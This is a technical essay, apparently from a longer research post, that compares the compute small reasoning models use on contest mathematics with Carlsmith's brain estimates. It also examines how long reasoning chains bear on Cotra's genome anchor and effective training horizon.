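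On a personal computer that works on one problem at a time, the chip would read the 6 GB of weights 40,000 times, or 240 terabytes in all. Qwen3-0.6B again has the advantage in that setting. At 32,000 tokens, it reads 97 terabytes of weights and cache, compared with 211 for the 3-billion-parameter model. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may be more suitable for local use.

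The threshold also depends on the size of the cache. When Sadhukhan and colleagues repeated the tests with the Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the threshold fell to 7 billion parameters. They attribute this to the 7-billion-parameter model's unusually small cache, which takes 1.75 GB for 32,000 tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Qwen3-8B. VibeThinker-3B comes from the same Qwen2.5 generation and has an even smaller cache, about 1.2 GB at that length, so the 14-billion-parameter threshold probably doesn't apply to it.

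A threshold of this kind also depends on how the models it compares were trained. The small Qwen3 models were far weaker at mathematics than VibeThinker-3B is. Better training for small models would lower the threshold, unless larger models improved by as much. The cost formula is more reliable than the threshold because it doesn't depend on how good the answers are.

*Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) tested the same six Qwen3 models and measured resource use by the memory that the weights and cache occupy. It tried about 1,700 combinations of model size, numerical precision, answer length, number of attempts and cache compression. Below a threshold of about 4.2 GB of weights, the size of Qwen3-4B at one byte per parameter, a larger or more precise model was a better use of memory than a longer answer. For example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens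 beat the 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000.

Both studies find that very small models make poor use of long answers, but they put the threshold in different places. Differences between their measures would produce such a gap. A cache's memory grows in proportion to the length of the answer, while the total amount read from it grows with the square of that length, so Kim and colleagues' measure penalises long answers less. Their measure also includes the model's weights, which counts against large models. At two bytes per parameter, VibeThinker-3B's weights take up about 6 GB, which puts it above their threshold.

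### Reading less of the cache

Sadhukhan and colleagues also propose a remedy, sparse attention, in which the model reads only the part of the cache that seems most relevant to the new token. If it reads a fixed number of earlier tokens each time, attention compute grows in proportion to the length of the answer instead of the square of the length.

The ideal version, top-k attention, reads the k tokens whose keys best match the query. It isn't practical, because finding those tokens means checking every key. Sadhukhan and colleagues tested a less demanding version that divides the cache into blocks, stores the average key of each block, and reads only the blocks whose averages best match the query. It matched the accuracy of full attention on AIME 2024 with 8.6 times fewer resources. Reading only the most recent tokens worked much worse.

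If the 3-billion-parameter model read only 1,024 earlier tokens at each step, in blocks of 16, the chip would read 1.5 terabytes of selected keys and values and 0.9 terabytes of block averages over 40,000 tokens, instead of 29 terabytes. The total would fall from 8.8 × 10¹⁵ to about 9 × 10¹⁴ eFLOPs, and parameter arithmetic would again be a substantial part of it.

Small models gain the most because they spend a larger share of their budget on the cache than larger models do. With ideal top-k attention, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were again the best choice over a wider range of budgets. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that the block version lets Qwen3-0.6B complete about 26 times as many tasks in a given time on a server with eight H200 chips. They calculated this from the speed of individual layers, without building a complete system. Their accuracy results are also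 somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best settings for each problem after seeing how every setting performed.

The later paper *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh* (2026) shows why sparse attention is harder to use on long answers by separating two kinds of error. A step that reads only part of the cache may miss something it needs. It also writes slightly wrong keys and values into the cache, which later steps use, so errors build up over a long chain of reasoning. The savings are therefore least certain for very long answers, where they would be largest. The paper proposes a way to repair these errors and tests it on three reasoning models.

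Another approach is to discard parts of the cache permanently. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of its best accuracy when its cache held only 8,000 tokens. Storing the cache at lower precision worked less well for small models, and four bits per number caused a significant drop in accuracy. Choosing what to discard may be harder than it seems. In *Random Attention* (2026), a method based on random choice scored 64% on AIME problems, compared with 57% for R-KV, the more elaborate method Kim and colleagues used.

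*HiSparse* (2026) stores the complete cache outside the chip's own memory and keeps only a fixed number of recently used entries on the chip. This lets more attempts fit on each chip without discarding any of the cache, but the method still relies on sparse attention to choose which entries to read.

Developers can also change the architecture before training. A layer with linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token, instead of storing a key and value for every token. The compute per token therefore stays constant, but the layer can't look up an earlier token exactly. Hybrid models combine linear-attention layers with full-attention layers. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 design as three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. The larger Qwen3.8-27B follows the same pattern, with linear attention in 48 of its 64 layers,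 according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026).

The smallest Qwen3.5 model is close to genome size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists it with 870 million parameters, 24 layers and two sets of keys and values per layer. Only six layers use full attention, so the cache grows by about 12,000 bytes per token, roughly a ninth as much as in Qwen3-0.6B. A 32,000-token answer would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ eFLOPs, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁶ for Qwen3-0.6B. This leaves out the linear layers' summaries, which add relatively little at this length. Reading the cache would still take about 30 times as many eFLOPs as the parameter arithmetic.

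Hybrid attention doesn't seem to prevent good reasoning. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B scores five points higher on AIME 2026 than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an earlier model with full attention in every layer. The two models were trained differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the architecture. The 870-million-parameter model needs little compute to write long answers, but it can't yet solve AIME problems with them.

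### Repeated attempts

VibeThinker-3B's ordinary AIME 2026 score is an average over 64 attempts at each problem, so it reflects the performance of a single attempt. The higher score from voting took 32 attempts per answer. If each attempt ran to 40,000 tokens, the 32 together would perform 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and use 2.8 × 10¹⁷ eFLOPs, or about two minutes of a B200's time. Their caches would take up 47 GB. Checking the claims in each solution would take more compute.

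Attempts at the same problem can share the cache of the problem statement, but each needs its own cache for its reasoning. Kim and colleagues calculate that Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.2 GB of cache for one answer of 30,000 tokens and 51 GB for 16 such answers, while its weights take up 1.4 GB at most.

Several short attempts still take less compute than one long attempt with the same total number of tokens, because attention spans fewer earlier tokens. For the 3-billion-parameter model, four attempts of 10,000 tokens take about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ eFLOPs, roughly a quarter of the compute for one attempt of 40,000. The short attempts can also run at the same time, whereas the tokens of a single attempt have to be generated one after another. But short attempts can't solve a problem that takes 30,000 tokens, and someone has to pick out the right answer from among them.

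Sadhukhan and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which is realistic only when a program can check the answers. Even though this measure favors repeated attempts, they found that a few attempts by the 14-billion-parameter model used compute better than many by a smaller one. Kim and colleagues instead chose the answer by majority vote, and found that repeated attempts justified the memory they used only for models above their 4.2 GB threshold.

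## How does that cost compare with the brain's, and with what the genome anchor assumed?

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, a contestant's brain performs 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in the 12 minutes allowed for a problem, about 1,500 times as many as the 3-billion-parameter model performs to write 40,000 tokens. This comparison depends on the 10¹⁵ figure, which is very uncertain. The model also does about 60,000 times less computation per parameter per second than the genome anchor assumed.

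### Carlsmith's estimates

Cotra drew on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith looked for a rate of computation that would be enough, given the right software, to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, which he also describes in a shorter piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

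Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second. So 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each. He also allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires. Each calculation gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks this range plausibly covers learning too, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling are mostly too slow, imprecise or rare to add much.

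The functional method takes the computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people recognise about ten pictures a second, so a computer needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep pace. Carlsmith guesses, in his middle case, that classifying images occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that doing it as well as a person would take 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 uses. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and other reasonable ones give from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Estimates that start from the retina instead range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

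Carlsmith relies less on the other two methods. The limit method uses the minimum energy physics requires to erase information. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s, but this is not a strict ceiling because the brain may not use operations like ordinary FLOP. The communication method compares traffic between neurons with traffic inside computers. Its estimates range from 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith did not check them.

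Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which gives a sufficient number of bricks but not the minimum. He also found the arguments that his mechanistic range is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution worked within limits on volume, energy and genome size and could not redesign the brain from scratch.

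### A contest problem in brain time

The table divides the brain's computation over 12 minutes by three measures of what the model uses: arithmetic with its parameters (2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP), all arithmetic including attention (4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP), and arithmetic plus memory traffic (8.8 × 10¹⁵ eFLOPs).

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Brain's total in 12 minutes (FLOP) | Ratio to parameter arithmetic | Ratio to all arithmetic | Ratio with memory traffic |
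|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | 30 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁵ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3,000 | 1,500 | 82 |
| 10¹⁷ | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 300,000 | 150,000 | 8,200 |

Counting all the arithmetic is the fairest way to compare a model with the brain. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy, so his brain figures include nothing like the time a chip sits idle while it reads the cache. Whoever runs the model pays for that idle time, so Sadhukhan and colleagues are right to count it when choosing between models. But the delay arises because today's chips keep memory and processors apart, whereas the brain stores its long-term memories where it computes.

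The example also compares the model's compute on a hard problem with the contestant's on an average one. At 15,000 tokens, a more typical length, the model performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs nearly 6,000 times as many. Running the model 32 times at full length and voting on the answer lowers the ratio to about 47. These adjustments matter less than uncertainty about the brain's compute, which changes every ratio by a factor of 10,000.

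### Two readings of a subjective second

Cotra's formula uses FLOP per subjective second, which measures time by the data processed, rather than FLOP/s. This was clear enough for the language models of 2020, because they mostly processed text that a person would also have had to read or write. But a reasoning model produces most of its text for its own use. A contestant who thinks for 12 minutes about a hundred-word problem takes in very little data, and it isn't obvious how many words of reading the thinking should count as.

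One option is to use the contestant's time, so the attempt lasts 12 minutes however much the model writes. The other is to treat the reasoning tokens as data and count the time a person would need to read them. At Cotra's reading speed of four words a second, 40,000 tokens take about two hours.

| | Human time on the task | Human reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the attempt | 12 minutes | 2.1 hours |
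| FLOP per subjective second, parameters only | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| FLOP per subjective second, with attention | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| FLOP per parameter per subjective second, with attention | 220 | 21 |

Human time is the better choice for comparing a model with a brain, or for estimating how much computation it takes to do an hour of a person's work. If the model learned to solve the problem with half as many tokens, it would use less computation, and the measure should reflect that. If time were measured at reading speed instead, the parameter arithmetic per subjective second would stay the same, because the attempt would count as shorter.

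Reading speed suits the training formula better, because Cotra defines the horizon, H, as an amount of data. But F × H comes to 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per attempt on either clock, as long as F and H use the same one. Taking F from the 12 minutes and H from the two hours would overstate the computation about tenfold, and the opposite mix would understate it by the same factor.

### How far reasoning moves the compute-to-parameter ratio

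The genome anchor assumes 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, which is about 1.3 × 10⁷ FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Cotra expected ordinary networks to use 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Her central estimate for a large neural network, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, gives about 33.

A reasoning model's ratio is high by those standards but not extraordinary. On the human-time clock, the running example reaches 220, which is within Cotra's range for ordinary networks and short of the genome anchor by a factor of 60,000. On the reading-speed clock, it falls short of the anchor by a factor of more than 600,000. Smaller models have slightly higher ratios because attention compute doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of parameters. If Qwen3-0.6B wrote 32,000 tokens in the same 12 minutes, it would reach about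 370.

At two FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 750 million parameters would have to generate about 6.7 million tokens a second to reach the anchor's ratio. That is the combined output of about 120,000 copies, each generating 40,000 tokens in 12 minutes.

Attention brings a single very long chain closer to the anchor's amount of computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the chain's length. With the attention layout of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of genome size would perform 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the amount the anchor assumes for 12 minutes, in a chain of about 8 million tokens. That is 200 times as long as the running example and 125 times the window that VibeThinker-3B trained with. Nearly all of the computation would go into comparing each token with earlier ones, and there is little reason to expect that this alone would make a small model as capable as a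 brain.

A deeper difference is that a reasoning model runs its parameters over and over to produce an answer, while the genome directs the building of the network that does the thinking. That network has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which experience adjusts. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs only about 1 to 10 FLOP per synapse per second, which is ordinary for a neural network. The anchor's ratio is so high because it divides the compute used to run the finished brain by the size of the instructions for building it.

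A reasoning model also builds up stored data as it runs, but much less relative to its starting size than a brain does. After 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 GB of weights and a 3.5 GB cache, about three times as large. At one byte per synapse, a brain stores well over 100,000 times as much in its synapses as in its genome. The closest artificial equivalent of the genome would be a small program that generates a very large network. Cotra had this kind of mapping in mind when she doubted that researchers could find one quickly.

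### What the written steps add

Reusing parameters could still make up for having fewer of them, even at a modest ratio. Computer scientists have proved several results about this, which explain why reasoning tokens help so much on some problems.

In a single forward pass, a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) can perform only as many steps in sequence as its layers allow. The running example has 36 layers. It can do a lot in parallel within each layer, but in one pass it can't carry out a procedure that needs a thousand steps, each depending on the last. Writing a token feeds the result of one pass into the next, so over 40,000 tokens the model performs up to 1.4 million layers of computation in sequence.

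Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds as the chain gets longer. They measured the length of the chain against n, the length of the input:

- With no intermediate tokens, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. If standard conjectures hold, this excludes checking whether a route connects two points in a directed network.
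- With a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of n, they gain little, and still can't solve the route problem.
- With a number proportional to n, they can simulate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed set of states it is in.
- With a number that grows as a power of n, they can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n.

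In the proof, each token carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate t tokens of reasoning in roughly t² + n² steps.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention looks up the two earlier values that the next gate needs.

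Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. One task was to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing, while models that wrote out the partial results could do the task well. A chain of thought also gives a model more to learn from, so they trained a third group to predict the partial results without being able to use them as written steps. This group did much worse than the models that wrote the steps, especially when the networks had few layers. So the benefit came from the extra steps and not only from the extra training signal.

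Longer chains of thought keep adding power, however long they get. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that if a transformer may write r(n) tokens, with r(n) at least n, raising the limit to r(n)^(1+ε) lets it solve problems it could not solve before, for any ε above zero. Some ordinary problems also need long chains. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, cites work deriving the minimum number of tokens for various natural algorithmic tasks. This fits Laber and colleagues' finding that small and large models used about the same number of tokens at a given input length.

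### Why steps don't replace parameters

None of these proofs shows that a small model can do whatever a large one can. The construction by Li and colleagues stores the circuit's description in the position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. Those numbers are parameters, so a circuit with more gates needs more parameters. The construction also allows a different network for each input length.

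Merrill and Sabharwal avoid both problems, since one network with a fixed number of parameters handles inputs of every length. But that network simulates one particular Turing machine, and its parameters have to contain the machine's program. A network could instead simulate a universal machine, which runs any program in its input, but then someone has to supply the program. Long reasoning gives a model more time to run a program, but if a task needs a long program or many facts, they still have to come from the parameters or the input.

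Model size still matters when chains are long. Li and colleagues proved that when the number of tokens in the chain is any fixed power of the input length n, a transformer whose internal vectors can grow as a power of n can solve problems that one with much narrower vectors can't.

The theorems also assume a network that makes no mistakes. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised form of attention and a modified normalisation step. Real small models make frequent errors. If the smallest model that Laber and colleagues tested gets one addition in 26 wrong, a proof that it could in principle add a thousand numbers is of little practical use.

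### Looped models

A looped model reuses its parameters without generating extra tokens, by passing each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next one. This raises the computation per parameter in each forward pass, which is closer to what the genome anchor describes than a long chain of tokens is.

In principle, loops can replace much of a model's written reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which the model writes out only every L-th step and performs the rest inside the loop. The paper also notes that training on next-token prediction gives the model no direct feedback on the hidden steps, which may make them hard to learn when L is large.

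The measured gains are modest so far. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models that looped a block of layers one, two, four or eight times. They kept the number of layer computations per token the same, so models with more loops had fewer parameters. They then estimated how many ordinary parameters a looped model is worth at predicting text:

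Effective parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_rec the number in the loop, and r the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would mean that running a block four times is as good as having four different blocks, and 0 would mean that the repeats add nothing. At 0.46, running a block four times is as good as having about 1.9 different blocks. For example, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

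The exponent depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues added channels for passing information between loops, and fell to 0.38 with a common shortcut that trains only the later loops. *Parcae* (2026), another study of looped models, finds that the effect of looping follows predictable scaling laws, though it tested only small networks. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), a 770-million-parameter Parcae model matches an ordinary one with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same data. The looped model is almost exactly the size of the genome anchor's, and it matches an ordinary model less than twice its size.

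We can roughly estimate what the anchor would need by extending the formula far beyond the eight loops it was fitted to. A genome-sized model that processes about five tokens per subjective second would have to loop about 1.3 million times per token to reach 10¹⁶ FLOP. At an exponent of 0.46, its 750 million parameters would then be equivalent to about 500 billion. Cotra's large neural network has 600 times that many. Schwethelm and colleagues expect the gains from looping to level off, so the true equivalent would probably be much lower than 500 billion.

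Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, report a more favourable result at larger scale. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them per token, and runs each layer twice. They compared it with an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion per token. Loopie overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens of training and stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks.

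This doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, because they compared models trained with the same number of FLOP, while Gao and colleagues compared models that took the same time to train. Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie performs about 1.4 times as much computation per token. It can do this in the same time because storing fewer layers frees memory, which lets the chips work on larger batches. Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because the benefit of each further loop fell quickly.

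Loops seem to help more with reasoning than with knowledge. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) reports that they mainly help with mathematics, while adding a memory bank helps with common sense. *Tying the Loop* describes earlier work in which a looped model nearly matched, on reasoning tasks, a model with several times as many layers. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems, but their models may have been too small to show one.

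The evidence on knowledge is clearer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) measured how many made-up facts a model can memorise and found about two bits per parameter, whether the model ran once or looped four times. At that rate, storing the genome's 750 megabytes takes 3 billion parameters, the size of the running example. The genome anchor assumes one parameter per byte, or 750 million. Storing facts differs from encoding the plan of a brain, but the calculation suggests the anchor's assumption is somewhat low.

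A model can also combine loops with long reasoning. Gao and colleagues mention Huginn, an earlier model with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 loops. If it looped all its parameters and generated text as fast as the running example, its parameter arithmetic would take about 3,600 FLOP per parameter per second, still nearly 4,000 times less than the genome anchor assumed.

### Was the brain figure too high?

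A 3-billion-parameter model solves contest problems with about 1,500 times less arithmetic than a person would use under Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Either a brain needs far less than that, at least for this kind of work, or solving contest problems uses only a small part of what a brain does.

Carlsmith's functional method shows how the two explanations trade off. Suppose a contest problem occupies a share q of the brain's capacity, and that the brain and the model are equally efficient at it. Then:

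Brain's rate = 6.7 × 10¹¹ / q FLOP/s

The brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, matching Carlsmith's estimate, if q is 0.07%, and at about 7 × 10¹², just below his mechanistic range, if q is 10%. Nobody has measured q, so the model's success can't by itself show how fast the brain runs. A share of 0.07% falls within the 0.01% to 0.1% that Carlsmith guessed for recognising images, though it may seem tiny for something that demands a person's full attention.

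The case for a lower brain figure starts from Carlsmith's list of tasks. He was looking for a compute budget large enough to write code for a complex problem within an hour and to answer the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, within six. Small models now do easier versions of both with far less compute. This is direct evidence that such tasks don't require 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and it fits his view that the true requirement could be well below his estimate. But he claimed only that the budget should be enough for whichever task needs the most, so other tasks on the list could need less without contradicting his estimate.

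The equation also assumes that the brain and the model are equally efficient, which is doubtful. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster than a person can, using a minute fraction of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but this doesn't show that its processor could run a brain. Training optimized VibeThinker-3B for contest mathematics, which brains did not evolve to do, and much of the computation that lets it answer with little inference compute took place during training. The small amount of compute it uses on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence about the brain as a whole.

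Small models also lack much of what a brain provides, including broad knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that VibeThinker-1.5B trailed the leading models by 20 to 40 points on graduate-level science questions. A contestant's brain also sees, controls a body and learns from a problem while solving it, whereas the 3-billion-parameter model's weights don't change over 40,000 tokens. If Xu and colleagues are right that this kind of reasoning fits into few parameters, contest problems would take unusually little compute compared with other human thought.

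It is therefore more likely that contest problems use little of the brain's capacity than that Carlsmith's figure is a thousand times too high, though it could well be ten times too high. But Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks to use most of the brain's resources nearly optimally. If transformative work includes tasks like that, contest results give little reason to lower F, the compute for running the model in Cotra's formula. If it consists mainly of programming and mathematics with checkable answers, F could be hundreds or thousands of times lower than Cotra assumed.

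## Does a long chain of reasoning lengthen the effective horizon?

When a model is scored only at the end of an attempt, a longer chain of reasoning increases the computation needed for each training sample. A 40,000-token attempt by the 3-billion-parameter model takes about 80,000 times as much computation as predicting one token in pretraining. But small reasoning models have needed only millions of such attempts on top of trillions of tokens of pretraining, so the average horizon over their whole training stays close to one token. The average may not stay that short for skills that people build up over months.

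### The cost of one scored attempt

In Cotra's formula, F × H is the compute in one sample. In reinforcement learning on final answers, a sample is a rollout, or one complete attempt and its score. For the running example, F × H is 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and it rises with the length of the chain whether we count subjective seconds in human time or at reading speed. Doubling the chain to 80,000 tokens would triple F × H, because the computation for attention would quadruple.

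The choice of clock changes which of Cotra's ranges the attempt falls in. Cotra calls a horizon short if it lasts 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, and medium if it lasts 1,000 to 1 million, or about 1.7 weeks. The attempt lasts 720 seconds in human time, near the top of the short range, but 7,500 seconds at reading speed, near the bottom of the medium range. At reading speed, any chain of more than about 5,300 tokens would exceed the short range.

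The published medians for the two ranges differ by a factor of 3,000, so it would be a mistake to pick an anchor by its label. Both medians assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. At that rate, the 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP used in the whole 40,000-token attempt would last about a twentieth of a second. A typical sample in the short-horizon anchor takes nearly 700 times as much computation as the attempt.

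Each attempt also teaches the model very little. The Hugging Face model card for *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* describes a typical reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no credit for good intermediate steps. Such a score carries at most one bit of information, and it approaches that maximum only when the model succeeds about half the time. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to problems that VibeThinker-3B solved in about half its attempts. Before each phase of reinforcement learning, they also removed problems that it always or never solved. Within an attempt, every token gets the same credit, whether it helped or not.

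Sparse and noisy feedback lengthens the effective horizon under Cotra's definition. For a model that learned only from final scores, the length of an attempt would therefore be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of its effective horizon.

### How the number of samples grows with the horizon

Cotra assumed that the data needed for training grows in proportion to the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, using a task whose horizon they could adjust. At each step, a network saw a random handwritten digit from the MNIST image dataset and got a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Its answer did not affect which digit came next.

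Reinforcement learning algorithms usually credit an action with later rewards as well as the immediate one, and a discount rate, γ, sets how quickly that credit fades. Hilton and colleagues set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and varied the horizon h from 1 to 256 steps. At h = 1, an answer got credit only for its own reward. At larger values, it also got credit for the rewards from later digits, which it could not have influenced. Looking further ahead therefore added only noise, so they could measure the effect of a longer horizon by itself.

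They trained networks across a 512-fold range of sizes and counted the steps each one needed to reach 99% accuracy. The count closely followed a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon:

Steps needed ≈ a + b × h

The reason lies in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters. Each batch of data gives a noisy estimate of it, and Hilton and colleagues showed that the variance of this estimate is approximately:

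Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise in the task, and Π is the noise from giving credit to the wrong actions. The second term is zero at h = 1 and grows almost in proportion to h after that. A batch c times as large cancels a c-fold rise in variance, so the data needed scales with the variance. The fit was worse for the larger networks and for short horizons, where the number of steps sometimes fell as the horizon grew. Hilton and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

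Cotra's formula in effect sets a to zero. If a is large, multiplying the compute for short-horizon training by a longer horizon gives too high an estimate. For example, if a is 100 times b, going from a horizon of 1 to one of 40,000 multiplies the data needed by about 400 rather than 40,000. Hilton and colleagues agree that the proportional term eventually dominates, but they don't know whether it does in realistic tasks.

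The result assumes that steps are independent, but the steps in a chain of reasoning depend on each other. An early mistake can ruin everything after it, and a model that never reaches a right answer gets no useful signal. Laber and colleagues' smallest model got about one addition in 26 wrong. At that rate, a model would add 100 numbers correctly about once in 50 attempts, and 300 numbers less than once in 100,000. The compute needed to find a first success can therefore grow exponentially with task length, much faster than in the MNIST experiment, unless the model first gets better at individual steps.

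Hilton and colleagues also trained networks on video games. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2, a complex strategy game, as on MNIST with h = 1. The researchers think longer horizons could explain such differences. In every task except MNIST, the best network for a given compute budget was smaller than it would be for predicting text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. If long reasoning acts like a longer horizon, developers have another reason to train small models.

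One of their suggestions counts against the genome anchor, though. They propose measuring a model's size by its FLOP per forward pass instead of its parameter count when models differ greatly in how often they reuse parameters. A genome-like model would then count as very large, and its small number of parameters might reduce the training data it needs by much less than the anchor assumes.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

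Cotra's 2020 report gives several reasons why developers might be able to train a transformative model with shorter horizons than evolution had. Her idea of composing short steps comes closest to what reasoning models do. People usually make long-term decisions by explicit reasoning, and they can break that reasoning into small steps. A developer could train a model on the small steps, run it many times to build up a long argument or search, and then train it to imitate the final result directly. The model would learn what looks like a long-horizon task from short-horizon data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way. Its search combined many quick evaluations to find better moves, and the network learned to predict those moves.

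VibeThinker-3B's training has a similar structure. The model learned by imitating written solutions both before and after reinforcement learning. Imitation gives feedback on every token, so the horizon is one token. In the later round, Xu and colleagues favoured correct solutions that the model would have been fairly unlikely to write, since it had most to learn from those. In Cotra's version, the model learns to give the result without the intermediate steps, but VibeThinker-3B learned to write the steps. Imitation therefore reduced the compute needed to train it but did not shorten its answers.

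Her other reasons apply less directly to reasoning models:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to turn out well, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth, without waiting for the long-term result.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. Cotra expected a large enough model to learn arithmetic rules that work for numbers of any length. The models that Laber and colleagues tested fell well short of this, but they had no special training in addition.
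- The long-term part of a skill may be simple. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot trained with a horizon of about two minutes, while games last about 20. It was only mediocre at whole-game strategy, but it beat strong human players because it was so good at fast combat.
- The model may need to act only at the start of an episode. Waiting to see the consequences takes little computation if the environment is cheap to run.

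Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI argues in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* that methods like these make horizon length hard to use in forecasts. One way to estimate a task's horizon is to measure how training scales on it, but this takes many careful experiments and the answer applies only to the training method used. Even OpenAI's published measurements were probably wrong in places. The other way is to reason about how long feedback takes to arrive, which probably gives too high a figure. Someone learning to run a company gets a lot of useful feedback within days, but nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter tasks and say how much each one matters. Villalobos suggests splitting training into phases and estimating each one separately. He leans towards shorter horizons because researchers have already turned many long-horizon tasks into short-horizon learning problems.

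Small reasoning models have been trained in different ways, so a horizon measured from any one of the runs below would reflect the training recipe as much as the mathematics. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained DeepScaleR, estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 chips. They needed 3,800 hours, or about $4,500. They started from a distilled model and raised the limit on answer length in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. Because they did both, the 18-fold saving does not show how much raising the limit gradually contributed, and doing so harmed VibeThinker-3B. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) kept a single limit of about 16,000 tokens and slightly outperformed a model trained in nine stages, while using about half as many tokens.

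### Rollouts in real training runs

With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, Cotra's formula predicts that a 3-billion-parameter model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁰ samples, about 22 per parameter, and that a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs 3.7 × 10¹⁰. If each sample were a scored attempt at a contest problem, training would take tens of billions of attempts.

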